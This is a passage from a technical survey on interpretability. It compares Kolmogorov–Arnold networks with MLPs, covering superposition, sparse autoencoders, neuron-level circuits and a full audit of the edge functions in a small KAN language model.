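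Larger sets have a different problem, in that a single feature can merge several simpler properties. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The training penalty on active features favours the second solution, even though it has no separate features for colour and shape. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and, less helpfully, words starting with a capital E. But it accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so they may not break down completely into these parts.

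Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the most active features in more than 600 sparse autoencoders were slightly less clear than the rest. They gave a language model a feature's label and three pieces of text, and asked it to rank the texts by how strongly they would activate the feature. Guessing would give the right order 17% of the time. The model scored 61.8% on the quarter of features that contributed most to the total activity, and 64.1% on the rest. The difference is small, and two of the seven types of autoencoder didn't show it.

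Zhang and Wang also found that the most active features more often had nearly the same effect on the model as another feature. In one autoencoder, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", and they were rarely active together. Yet adding either feature's direction to the model's activity had a very similar effect, and both usually made the word "aim" more likely in a set of test prompts. A reader would naturally label the two features differently based on when they were active, and those labels would not show that their effects were so similar.

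### A partial return to neurons

Recent work suggests that researchers may have given up on neurons too soon. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that could choose between verb forms on its own, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They left about 200 neurons intact, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, and fixed all others at their average activity. The model's preference for the correct verb barely changed. It took at least as many sparse-autoencoder features to get the same result.

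Earlier comparisons used the output of an MLP layer, where the neurons' activity has already been mixed together. Much of the improvement came when Arora and colleagues instead used the activity of the neurons themselves, which made the sets about 100 times smaller. They suspect that this works because the fixed nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors keeping useful quantities on individual neurons. The curves of a KAN also act on each hidden node separately, so its nodes might have the same advantage.

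The researchers also asked the model questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For this question, their method found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful labels, which formed groups for ideas such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

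Huang and colleagues couldn't change the model's behaviour with single neurons, which seems to contradict this result, but the two studies used different models and tasks. Huang and colleagues also started from labels and then asked whether the neurons mattered, whereas Arora and colleagues calculated which neurons mattered before reading their labels. Labels thus seem more useful for describing a mechanism than for finding one.

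Even so, Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete set of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily. The connections between neurons are a bigger problem, because they had to keep about 100,000 of them to preserve over 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb. In a KAN, each of these connections would have its own curve.

### Labels, weights and curves

A neuron label and an edge plot both look like readable descriptions of one part of a network, but they provide different kinds of information. Weights belong in the comparison as well:

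| | What a reader learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a neuron | Roughly which inputs activate it | It may fail on new inputs or leave out other meanings |
| Weight in an MLP | The exact multiplier on one connection | The reader may not know what either end represents |
| Edge plot in a KAN | The exact output of one connection for each input value in the plotted range | The reader may not know what either end represents |

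An edge plot is part of the network's arithmetic, so experiments can't refute it as they can a neuron's label, which is an empirical guess about meaning. But weights are also part of the arithmetic, and nobody calls a table of weights an explanation, so the value of edge plots can't come from their exactness alone.

A supporter of KANs can answer that a curve contains more usable information than a number. A weight of 0.7 in an MLP shows only that each extra unit of input adds 0.7 to the next node. A curve might show that an input has no effect below 2, a strong effect between 2 and 5, and no further effect after that. Curves also allow more precise edits, because changing one bump of a spline affects only a short stretch of the input's range, whereas changing a weight affects the contribution of every nonzero input value.

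This answer is clearly right for a single connection, but part of the advantage comes from comparing one edge function with one weight. An edge function with a grid size of 3 has six adjustable bumps and two scaling factors, so it should be compared with eight weights. Several neurons in an MLP can also add up to a curve in one variable that a reader could plot. The real advantage of a KAN is that its parameters always come in groups that can be plotted, while nothing in the design of an MLP ties a group of neurons to one variable.

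Rewriting a ReLU network as a KAN puts a curve on every connection but makes the network no easier to understand. A curve is more informative than a number only if training has given it an informative shape, like the logarithms in the division network.

The case for readable curves is strongest in the first layer, where each curve's input is a named variable. In the seventeen-input knot network, for example, the diagram helped researchers pick out three important properties. But the earlier MLP analysis of the same data had also found important properties, without edge plots. To measure how much the curves help, one would have to train a KAN and an MLP to the same accuracy, give people either the KAN's curves or the MLP's weights, and compare how well they predict outputs and choose edits. None of the studies discussed so far did this.

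In deeper layers, a reader also needs to know what the hidden node represents, so the problem of labels returns. Suppose someone labels a node "song titles", and the curve leading out of it rises steeply. If the label were only as accurate as the ones Huang and colleagues tested, the node would be inactive for 36% of the phrases that fit the label, and half of the phrases that activate it would have nothing to do with song titles. The curve would still be exact, but it would often be wrong to conclude from it that song titles strongly increase the value of the next node. The reader could discover this only by testing the label on new inputs, as with any neuron.

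## Whether units with several meanings return in wide Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Many neurons in MLPs are polysemantic, and nothing in the KAN architecture prevents hidden nodes from having several meanings too. The flexible learned curves make one kind of sharing between features easier, but they also favor keeping some features separate during training.

### Why sharing pays

The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it with artificial data in which most features were zero most of the time. They trained small networks to squeeze the features x into a smaller number of hidden values h, and then to recover them:

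h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which one feature moves the hidden values, and b is a list of constants. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of different importance with two hidden values. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones in directions at right angles and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

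The smallest example has two yes/no features and a single hidden value, h = x₁ − x₂. The output ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second. Both are correct as long as at most one feature is active. If both are active, h is 0 and both outputs are wrongly 0. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of error interference.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates when sharing is worth the interference. If each of the two features is active with probability p, independently of the other, a network that stores only x₁ and always outputs zero for x₂ has an expected squared error of p. The network that shares makes two errors, but only when both features are active, so its expected error is 2p². For p = 0.01, that is 0.0002 instead of 0.01. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, and its relative advantage grows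 as the features get rarer. Language has many rare features. Elhage and colleagues give the example that hardly any words refer to Martin Luther King.

Sharing a hidden value among features helps only if the network can read that value nonlinearly. The best linear estimate from h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. When Elhage and colleagues removed the ReLU, their networks never stored more features than they had hidden values. They also warn that it is very unclear how far results from such simple networks apply to real ones.

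The two-feature network is a KAN of shape [2, 1, 2], with the straight lines x₁ and −x₂ leading into the hidden node and two curves with one bend each leading out. So a KAN can have superposition, and the remaining question is whether training produces it.

### Several meanings without a shortage of nodes

A node can be polysemantic even when the network has plenty of room. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features and two nodes, where each feature could have a node of its own but the network stores a rotated version instead:

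h₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

h₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

Each node now responds to both features, but this isn't superposition, because the features' directions are still at right angles and the network loses no information. Rotating the values back would give two nodes with one meaning each. Shi and colleagues also describe research showing that several features can end up represented by the same neuron by chance when training starts. A penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them together, even if other neurons are free.

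A node sometimes seems to have several meanings because the reader doesn't know the single concept it represents. Suppose a node in a medical model computes weight divided by height squared. Someone who has never heard of the body mass index might notice that the node's output is high for heavy people and also for short people, and conclude that it has two meanings.

These distinctions matter because each problem needs a different remedy. Adding nodes would help a network that has too few, but it wouldn't undo a rotation. Neither adding nodes nor undoing a rotation would help a reader who lacks the concept.

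### Computing with shared neurons

So far the hidden layer has only stored features. In computation in superposition, a layer computes more functions than it has neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how a layer can check, for every pair of yes/no features, whether both are active. One neuron per pair could do this by computing ReLU(x + y − 1), but 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. They instead connect each neuron to a random selection of features, so that it activates when at least two of them are active. To check a pair, they average the neurons connected to both features. Other features sometimes activate these neurons too, but the average stays close to the right answer if only a few features are active at a time.

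For a fixed error, the number of neurons in this construction grows more slowly than any power of the number of features. That growth rate does not make the construction practical. Shi and colleagues calculate that one factor in the formula is about 25 billion for a million features.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing with features takes far more neurons than storing them. A layer of m neurons can store a number of rare features that grows exponentially with m. But a network with a fixed number of layers and limited precision has only about m² weights to specify which functions it computes. If the weights must be able to encode any task in a certain broad family, the network can have at most about m²/log m outputs. In a KAN with grid size G, every connection has G + 3 adjustable bumps instead of one weight, so the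 same counting argument allows roughly G + 3 times as many outputs, though training may not use that extra capacity.

Researchers have disagreed about whether training produces computation in superposition even in MLPs. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active inputs. It did better than a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like a clear example of computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons gained this advantage by correcting for a connection that bypassed them and mixed a little of every input into the other outputs. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

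One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, then found a version that does seem to work. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the bypass and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. This penalises large errors so heavily that ignoring half the functions is a bad strategy. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well, whereas with squared errors it still learned 50 and ignored 50. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. As a test, they copied the activity produced by one feature onto another feature's neurons, and the strongest output switched to the second feature every time.

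Such solutions may depend on the task as well as the training objective. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network on the pairs problem that Hänni and colleagues had analysed. The network learned a simple, fully dense solution that doesn't match the theoretical constructions.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the dispute over the 50-neuron network as a question about which "decoding interface" a trained network maintains, meaning how later computations can read the features off the neurons. KANs differ most from MLPs in this respect, because their later nodes apply a curve to each hidden value instead of multiplying it by a weight.

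### Two features on one node

The following KAN is a constructed example that nobody has trained. It has two yes/no inputs, a and b, one hidden node and four outputs. The curves into the node are straight lines, and they give it the value

z = a + 2b

The four outgoing curves recover a, b, "a and b", and "exactly one of a and b":

| a | b | z | Curve for a | Curve for b | Curve for "a and b" | Curve for "exactly one" |
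|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The curve for a goes up, down and up again. The curve for b rises between 1 and 2, the curve for "a and b" stays flat until 2 and then rises, and the last curve rises and then falls. These shapes are easy to describe, and a single cubic polynomial can pass through any four such points, so even the coarsest spline is flexible enough.

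a and b don't interfere, because each combination of them has its own value of z. In the earlier example with h = x₁ − x₂, the value 0 could mean that both features were active or that neither was, so sharing helped only when the features were active less than half the time. Here, sharing works however often a and b are active. This kind of sharing might therefore appear in a KAN even where the usual argument for superposition doesn't apply.

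An MLP could use the same code, but decoding it would take more neurons. If a and b are independent and each is active half the time, the best straight-line reading of z accounts for 80% of the variance of b and only 20% of the variance of a. To recover a exactly, an MLP could use three ReLU neurons:

a = ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 1) + 2·ReLU(z − 2)

In a KAN, one edge function does this. A penalty on the number of active curves could even encourage sharing nodes. The network above has six curves, while one with separate nodes for a, b and a + b needs eight to produce the same four outputs.

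This small network is still easy to understand, because a and b are named inputs and a reader can see both lines entering the node. Deep inside a wide KAN, a and b might be the results of hundreds of earlier curves. A reader who looked for the inputs that activate the node most would find only cases with z = 3, and would probably label it "a and b". Someone using that label might raise z from 1 to 2 to bring the node closer to "a and b", but this would switch a off and b on. The outgoing curves would do little to reveal this mistake, since a hill or a zigzag can also be a sensible function of a single quantity. Plotting how often each value of z occurs would help, because four separate spikes are hard to explain with one smoothly varying quantity.

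### How many features fit on a node

To store k yes/no features in this way, a node needs a separate value for each of the 2ᵏ combinations:

z = a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹aₖ

The curve that recovers a₁ has to switch between 0 and 1 at every step, across eight levels for three features and 1,024 for ten.

The grid size sets one limit on how many features a node can hold. A cubic spline with a grid size of 3 has six adjustable bumps, which is enough to assign any output to each of the four levels that two features produce, but not to each of the eight that three features produce. With a grid size of 1,000, the limit under the same requirement would be nine features. Each added feature doubles the number of levels, so doubling the grid size adds only about one feature per node.

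Noise sets another limit. Shi and colleagues note that if a hidden value lies between −R and R, and two values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, there are at most 1 + 2R/δ usable levels. With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives 201 levels, enough for seven features.

In a wide layer, much of the noise would come from other inputs. Suppose a node has 384 incoming curves. Two supply a and 2b, and the other 382 each add an unrelated amount with a typical size of 0.05. If these amounts are independent, their sum has a typical size of about 1, as large as the gap between neighbouring levels. So the node can hold a and b this way only if training makes nearly all the other curves flat. In an unpruned KAN, this kind of sharing is probably rare, or limited to two or three features with widely spaced levels.

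Schmidt-Hieber (2020) takes the same idea to its limit in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, showing that a single sum can store any number of inputs completely by interleaving their digits. For x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, the inner curves spread out the digits to give 0.3070 and 0.0502, which add up to 0.3572. This sum determines both x and y, so one outer function can compute any function of the two from it. A KAN with one hidden node could therefore compute anything if its curves could be jagged enough.

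These functions would have to be very jagged. The inner curves in this construction jump at every number with finitely many digits, and the outer function can jump even when the target is smooth. Schmidt-Hieber also gives a version with a better-behaved outer function and an upper limit on how steep it is. For a target that takes values between −1 and 1 and is constant on each square of a 2ᵏ × 2ᵏ grid, the limit is 2 × 9ᵏ, which is 18 for a 2 × 2 grid and 118,098 for a 32 × 32 grid.

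A node that held many features in this way would therefore have steep, irregular outgoing curves. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* measured mostly smooth curves, though they were rougher at larger grid sizes. Their smoothness is evidence against many features per node, but it doesn't rule out two, for which gentle curves are enough. Smooth curves are also compatible with ordinary superposition, in which features overlap across many nodes.

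### Why features might line up with nodes

KAN nodes may also be less likely than other units to have several meanings. A nonlinear function acts on each node separately, as it does on the neurons that Arora and colleagues studied, and this may keep features on individual nodes. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and point out that individual neurons are worth interpreting only in a layer that has one. Without one, rotating the layer's inputs and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the network's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with individual units.

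Suppose the next layer of a KAN needs the square of a feature f₁. If f₁ has a node of its own, one parabola is enough. In the rotated version from earlier, f₁ is (h₁ + h₂)/√2, and its square is

f₁² = ½h₁² + h₁h₂ + ½h₂²

The middle term is an interaction between the two nodes, so the network would need another layer to produce it. In an MLP, the weights can undo the rotation before the fixed nonlinear function applies. Training should therefore favour KANs that keep a feature on its own node if later layers have to apply a nonlinear function to it. This does not hold for features that the next layer only adds up, because linear component functions can undo a rotation too.

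The difference could matter inside a transformer, where every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues cite this stream as an example of a representation without a privileged basis, because the layers read it through weights. If a KAN replaced the MLP, its curves would act on each number in the stream separately, and some features might line up with individual numbers. The attention layers would still mix the numbers through weights, so the pressure on features to line up this way would be weaker than in a plain KAN.

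Architectural pressure of this kind does not guarantee that each unit has only one meaning. MLP neurons also have a privileged basis, yet many of them are polysemantic. SoLU, an earlier design, reduces neurons' average activity to make them easier to interpret, but *Sparse Transformer* (2026) warns that this can hide a neuron's additional meanings instead of removing them. *Sparse Transformer* therefore uses a strict rule that leaves only a fixed number of neurons active at a time.

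The argument for alignment also applies mainly to rotations. If a network needs more features than it has nodes, some features must share a node, whatever the shape of the curves. The flexible curves that make it useful for a KAN to give a feature its own node also let it separate two features that share one. We can't tell by reasoning alone which effect is stronger, and the answer probably depends on the width, the grid size and how rare the features are.

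### The nearest evidence

Adler, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing this question in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. (This is not the Adler who worked with Shavit.) They replaced the MLPs in a transformer with KAN layers whose edge functions are polynomials, and trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. Its validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, was 2.89, nearly the same as that of a conventional GPT-2 model with more parameters.

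Adler and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activity to find out what it represented, rather than simply labeling its nodes. They then traced the resulting features back to the polynomials. In a case study, they identified polynomials involved in processing sentiment, and they propose changing such polynomials to alter the model's outputs.

Sparse autoencoders are a standard tool and would find features even in a network whose nodes had one meaning each, so their use here doesn't show that the nodes were polysemantic. The study does show that researchers who favour KANs still found a separate search for features useful, even with readable edge functions. The model is also small, and Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models.

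In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) introduced the similarly named KAN-SAE, which puts learned curves into the autoencoder and leaves the model under study unchanged. That model, a weather forecaster called SONNY, is a transformer, not a KAN. A standard autoencoder passes every feature through the same ReLU, whereas KAN-SAE learns a separate spline for each one. KAN-SAE used 975 of 1,024 possible features, compared with 566 for the standard version, but reproduced slightly less of the model's activity (84.2% of the variance instead of 86.6%). The feature counts are not fully comparable, because Cheon counts a KAN-SAE feature as in use if its spline is large enough, while the usual criterion is whether a feature ever becomes active.

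One feature responded to heatwaves in western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, during a record-breaking heatwave. Its curve stayed near zero in ordinary weather and then rose steeply. The closest feature in the standard autoencoder was centred over the Middle East. For a typhoon in the western Pacific, both versions found a feature within three degrees of the storm. So learned curves can help find some features in a conventional network, but these results don't show how many meanings the nodes of a KAN have.

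Nobody seems to have directly measured and published whether units with several meanings return in wide Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs). The detailed survey of superposition research by Shi and colleagues does not mention KANs.

### An experiment that would measure it

A first experiment could use artificial data, so that the features are known. Researchers might generate 100 yes/no features, each active with probability p, and train KANs to output each feature, along with "and" and "exactly one" for selected pairs. They would vary p, the grid size and the number of hidden nodes (say, from 25 to 200), and repeat each run with several random seeds. They would then compare the KANs with MLPs trained to the same accuracy.

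For each node, they would first measure how much of its variance each feature accounts for, and count the features above some threshold. They would then check how accurately they can recover each feature from the node, once with a straight line and once with a flexible curve. Shi and colleagues stress that a claim about superposition has to specify the decoder type. This is especially true of KANs, because a curve may recover a feature that a straight line cannot.

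The possible explanations predict different results:

| | Rare features (small p) | Common features (p near one half) | More hidden nodes | Larger grid size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary superposition | Much sharing | Little sharing | Less sharing | Little change |
| Separate levels, as in z = a + 2b | Sharing possible | Sharing possible | Less need to share | More features per node |
| Alignment with nodes | One feature per node if there are enough nodes | One feature per node if there are enough nodes | Cleaner nodes | Uncertain |

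The researchers would need two controls. To test for alignment, they could rotate the hidden values at random and count features again. If the real nodes had no fewer meanings than the rotated mixtures, they would be no better aligned with features than random directions. The researchers would also need to compare the trained network with an untrained one. Hänni and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights, it is already possible to read off whether any two features are both active, provided few features are active at a time. Being able to recover a feature therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. To test that, the researchers would have to change a node's value as if only one feature had changed, and check whether the outputs change accordingly.

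The second experiment would use a language model, where nobody has a list of the true features. Researchers could train two transformers to the same loss, one with KAN layers and one with MLPs, and label the hidden nodes of both. They would then test the labels on new kinds of text, compare the nodes with random directions, and change individual nodes to see whether the effects match the labels. Earlier studies have used all of these methods on MLP neurons.

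Ordinary sparse autoencoders might be misleading here. They compute each feature as a ReLU of a weighted sum of the node values, so a feature can't both rise and fall as a single node's value increases. If a KAN stored a and b as z = a + 2b on one node and nowhere else, no feature of such an autoencoder could be active exactly when a is, because it would have to rise, fall and rise again as z increases. An autoencoder with learned curves, like the one Cheon used on the weather model, could represent that feature, so it would make sense to try both kinds on a trained KAN.

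## A language model whose 884,736 edge functions were all examined

In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (July 2026), Alves and Vicente trained small transformers with KAN feed-forward layers, then used a computer to reconstruct every edge function in those layers and measure its shape. No other study has come as close to examining a whole language model one function at a time.

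### The model and its training text

The transformer has six layers and represents each token as 384 numbers. Conventionally, each layer would contain an MLP that expands these numbers to 1,536 hidden nodes and then reduces them to 384 again. Alves and Vicente replaced each MLP with a single KAN layer from 384 nodes to 384 nodes. That gives 384² = 147,456 edge functions per layer and 884,736 in total.

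Each output of such a KAN layer is a sum of 384 curves, each taking a single input, so the inputs don't interact within the sum. They can interact only in the normalisation that rescales the 384 numbers before they reach the curves, in the attention layers that move information between tokens, or when one layer feeds the next. Each curve has six adjustable numbers, so the edge functions hold about 5.3 million of the model's 9.8 million parameters. Most of the rest are in the attention layers, which the audit doesn't cover.

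The main training text comes from *GuppyLM*, a tiny language model built to reply as a fish called Guppy. The text consists of 60,000 synthetic conversations on 60 topics, in which Guppy talks in short lowercase sentences about water, food and life in a tank. The vocabulary has only 2,393 tokens. Alves and Vicente trained their model to predict Guppy's replies but not the user's messages.

To check whether their findings applied beyond a model that speaks as a fish, they repeated the audit on models trained on BabyLM's Strict-Small collection, about 10 million words of text. BabyLM is a recurring challenge to train language models on what *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) calls "human-sized amounts of data". These models had a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and learned to predict every token.

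### How the curves were rebuilt and measured

The trained network stores the six learned numbers that define each edge function, so rebuilding one requires no guesswork. At a grid size of 2, these numbers are the heights of five bumps and the scaling factor of the base curve. To plot each function, the computer evaluated it at 200 points across its grid. After 500 of the 8,000 training steps, the software moved each grid to match the input values at that time, so the plots should mostly cover the ranges the model uses.

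The first measure is a nonlinearity score, which compares a curve f with a straight line fitted to it:

nonlinearity = ‖f − f_line‖ / ‖f‖

The double bars stand for the typical size of a function over the 200 points. A straight line scores 0, and a parabola between −1 and 1 scores about 0.67. Alves and Vicente count a curve as nonlinear if it scores more than 0.1. This threshold is low, because at 0.1 the straight-line fit still accounts for 99% of the curve's squared size. The base curve alone scores about 0.23 between −1 and 1.

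Alves, in *KAN for Language Models*, a set of slides about the project, gives the formula for the second measure, activity. It is the root mean square of the curve's height:

activity = √(average of f(x)² over the 200 points)

A curve with an activity of at most 0.01 counts as inactive. Activity can be computed without any text, but it can mislead, because a flat curve at a height of 0.5 has an activity of 0.5 even though it adds the same constant for every input.

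The other two measures test how well a few shapes can summarise the curves. Functional principal component analysis finds the standard shapes that, mixed in different amounts, best reproduce a whole collection of curves. The result is the share of the variation among the curves that the best four shapes capture. The closed-form fit compared the most active curves (a top 50) with a library of six smooth functions, and counted a match if a function explained at least 99% of a curve's variation. This test therefore leaves out more than 99.9% of the curves.

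### What the curves look like

In the network trained on fish conversations, 87.8% of the edge functions were nonlinear and only 0.4% were inactive. The median nonlinearity score was 0.281, and Alves reports that it ranged only from 0.279 to 0.282 across layers. At the median, a straight line accounts for about 92% of a curve's squared size, so a typical curve is a gently bent line. Four shapes captured 99.9% of the variation in every layer, and more than 93% of the most active curves had a closed-form fit.

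The nonlinear share of edge functions was very stable, staying between 88.25% and 88.43% in three training runs with different random seeds. On the BabyLM text it averaged 88.4% over five runs. But two networks could each have 88% nonlinear edge functions even if the function on the same connection had quite a different shape in each.

For comparison, Alves and Vicente constructed similar curves for a conventional MLP. They set all inputs except one to zero, varied that one from −2 to 2, and recorded the effect on one output. The median nonlinearity of these curves was 0.268, slightly below the KAN's, but the small gap means little because the two kinds of curve cover different input ranges. In the first layer of a larger conventional model trained on Wikipedia articles, the median was 0.293, nearly the same as the 0.294 for the KANs trained on BabyLM.

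The shapes therefore don't distinguish the KAN from an MLP. The difference is that a KAN edge function gives the exact contribution of one input whatever the values of the others, while an MLP probe is valid only when the other 383 inputs are zero, which practically never happens in use.

### The same measurements on an untrained network

To find out whether the curves had these properties because the network had learned something, Alves and Vicente also measured a network with random starting values. The comparison for the BabyLM models looks like this:

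| | After training | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Median nonlinearity | 0.294 | 0.272 |
| Nonlinear curves | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Inactive curves | 0.44% | 0.52% |
| Variation captured by four shapes | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Closed-form fit among the most active curves | 92.8% | 64.3% |

The untrained network gives the same 99.9% figure, so the figure isn't evidence that the model learned four basic operations for language. The figures match because every curve with a grid size of 2 is a mixture of five bumps and the base curve. Six shapes are therefore enough for any such collection, and since neighbouring bumps overlap, it isn't surprising that four nearly suffice. An earlier draft of the study reported only 82.3% for the untrained network, which would have made the result look like an effect of training. Alves and Vicente could not reproduce that number and withdrew it.

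The share of nonlinear curves doesn't reflect training either. It was slightly higher in the untrained network, which makes sense because the base curve is already well above the threshold. Only the closed-form fit clearly improved with training, by nearly 30 percentage points on both kinds of text. Training seems to make the most active curves smoother, but Alves and Vicente present the fits only as good approximations over the observed range and don't claim to have found laws. Sovrano and colleagues showed on physics formulas that several functions can fit the same stretch of curve about equally well.

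### What happens when the curves get more freedom

The second control raises the grid size, to see whether a trained network still prefers simple curves when more complicated ones are available. Alves and Vicente trained the same model on fish conversations at four grid sizes:

| Grid size | Bumps per curve | Validation loss | Variation captured by four shapes | Same figure before training | Closed-form fit among the most active curves |
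|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.312 | 91% | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 13 | 0.371 | 75% | 65% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 23 | 3.02 | 62% | – | 1% |

At a grid size of 5, fewer than one in five of the most active curves still match a closed-form function in the library, and the curves become rougher. Alves and Vicente conclude that the smooth, closed-form curves they found are a property of KANs with a small grid, not of KAN language models in general. The row for a grid size of 20 provides little evidence on this, because that network had not learned the task after 16,000 training steps.

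The loss at the third grid size is 0.083 worse than at the first, while the gap between the KAN and a conventional MLP on this task is only about 0.011. The paper is therefore generous in describing the losses at the first three grid sizes as comparable. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the third network, because the collapse already happens at a grid size of 5, where the loss is only 0.024 worse than at the first.

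A model of this size doesn't need a larger grid for this task, because the smallest grid size, 2, gave both the simplest curves and the lowest loss. It is unknown whether that size would also be best for a larger model trained on varied text. If it weren't, developers would have to choose between better predictions and simpler curves.

### Removing the least active curves

Alves and Vicente also used the audit to prune the model. They ranked all 884,736 edge functions by activity, set the least active ones to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted. Removing 20–25% of the functions raised the loss by less than 0.005, which means the model gives the correct token a probability about 0.5% lower on average.

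They then removed hidden nodes from the conventional MLP, choosing them by how strongly they responded to data, by the size of their weights, or at random. The table shows the increase in loss over each intact model:

| Share removed | KAN curves, by activity | KAN curves, at random | MLP nodes, by response | MLP nodes, by weight | MLP nodes, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
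| 30% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.072 | 0.011 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.591 | 0.029 | 0.538 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 0.073 | 1.591 | 0.088 | 1.983 | 0.236 |

The best MLP method does nearly as well as the KAN method, so tolerating the loss of many parts isn't unique to KANs. The comparison also somewhat favours the KAN, because removing single connections is finer-grained than removing whole nodes.

In the MLP, removing up to 30% of the nodes at random did little harm, so choosing them carefully brought hardly any benefit. In the KAN, removing 30% of the curves at random was about 25 times as harmful as removing the least active 30%. Activity can therefore be used to identify curves that the model can spare, without running the model on any text.

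### Judging the audit by the four tests

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its outputs, find the cause of an output, edit the network with the expected effect, and rule out unwanted behaviour. The audit helps somewhat with editing. A reader who knows that a curve is nearly flat at zero can expect that removing it will change little, and the pruning experiment confirms this for whole groups of curves. But the audit doesn't show how to make a chosen change, such as stopping Guppy from talking about food.

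A list of 884,736 curves with their nonlinearity scores contributes almost nothing to prediction. It doesn't let a person calculate the next token, which the model itself can do.

The audit is least informative about what causes the model's outputs. It identifies no features, traces no circuits (groups of connected parts that together produce a behaviour), and explains no individual outputs. For example, in one sample reply published with GuppyLM, the fish says goodnight to its tank and its water. If the KAN version gave the same reply, the audit would not show which curves made it mention the tank. Alves and Vicente acknowledge that claims about causes would need separate interventions. Alves lists as future work finding the edge functions responsible for fish talk and mapping which ones respond to which tokens.

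According to Barez and colleagues, such an intervention has to establish whether a group of parts is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. The group is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour worse, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything else is neutralised. In practice, these groups, called circuits, are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Barez and colleagues also caution that features, whether extracted from a trained network or designed into it, are "units of analysis rather than complete explanations".

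The audit can't rule out unwanted behaviour either. The highest and lowest points of the curves limit what a feed-forward layer can add to each of its 384 outputs, as long as the inputs stay within the plotted range. But these outputs aren't labelled, and limits on them don't establish what Guppy will never say.

### What interventions on edge functions can show

In *Temporal Functional Circuits*, Naveen Mysore (2026) intervened in this way on KANs that forecast time series such as weather measurements. Mysore argues that plotting the curves doesn't explain a forecast, because a plot doesn't show which past measurements drove a curve's output, whether later layers suppressed that output, or whether the forecast would change without the curve.

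Mysore's networks add a KAN correction to a simple linear forecast. Mysore ranked the edge functions in the first KAN layer by the distance between their highest and lowest points, then removed the top 50. This increased the squared error on the weather data by only 0.15%, while removing 50 random functions had no measurable effect. In a separate test, Mysore removed only the splines from the top 20 functions and kept their base curves. This did 41% as much damage as removing the 20 functions completely, so the learned shapes were useful to the model. On a dataset where the network barely used its KAN part, the figure was 6%.

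Mysore could also identify where a curve got its information. The three highest-ranked curves in one part of the weather network all drew on the most recent sixteen time steps. Yet removing any one of these curves had almost no effect, and Mysore cautions that edge functions are "not automatically human-semantic". Even this more thorough analysis doesn't show what each curve represents. Interpreting the curves in a language model would be harder still, because a sentence is a much more complex source than the last sixteen measurements.

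### How long it would take to read them all

A person who looked at each of the 884,736 curves for ten seconds would need about 102 days without a break, or 307 days at eight hours a day. Removing the least active quarter first would reduce the 102 days to 77. A model with twelve layers and a width of 768, the size of the smallest GPT-2, would have about 7.1 million curves, which would take 819 days to view without a break.

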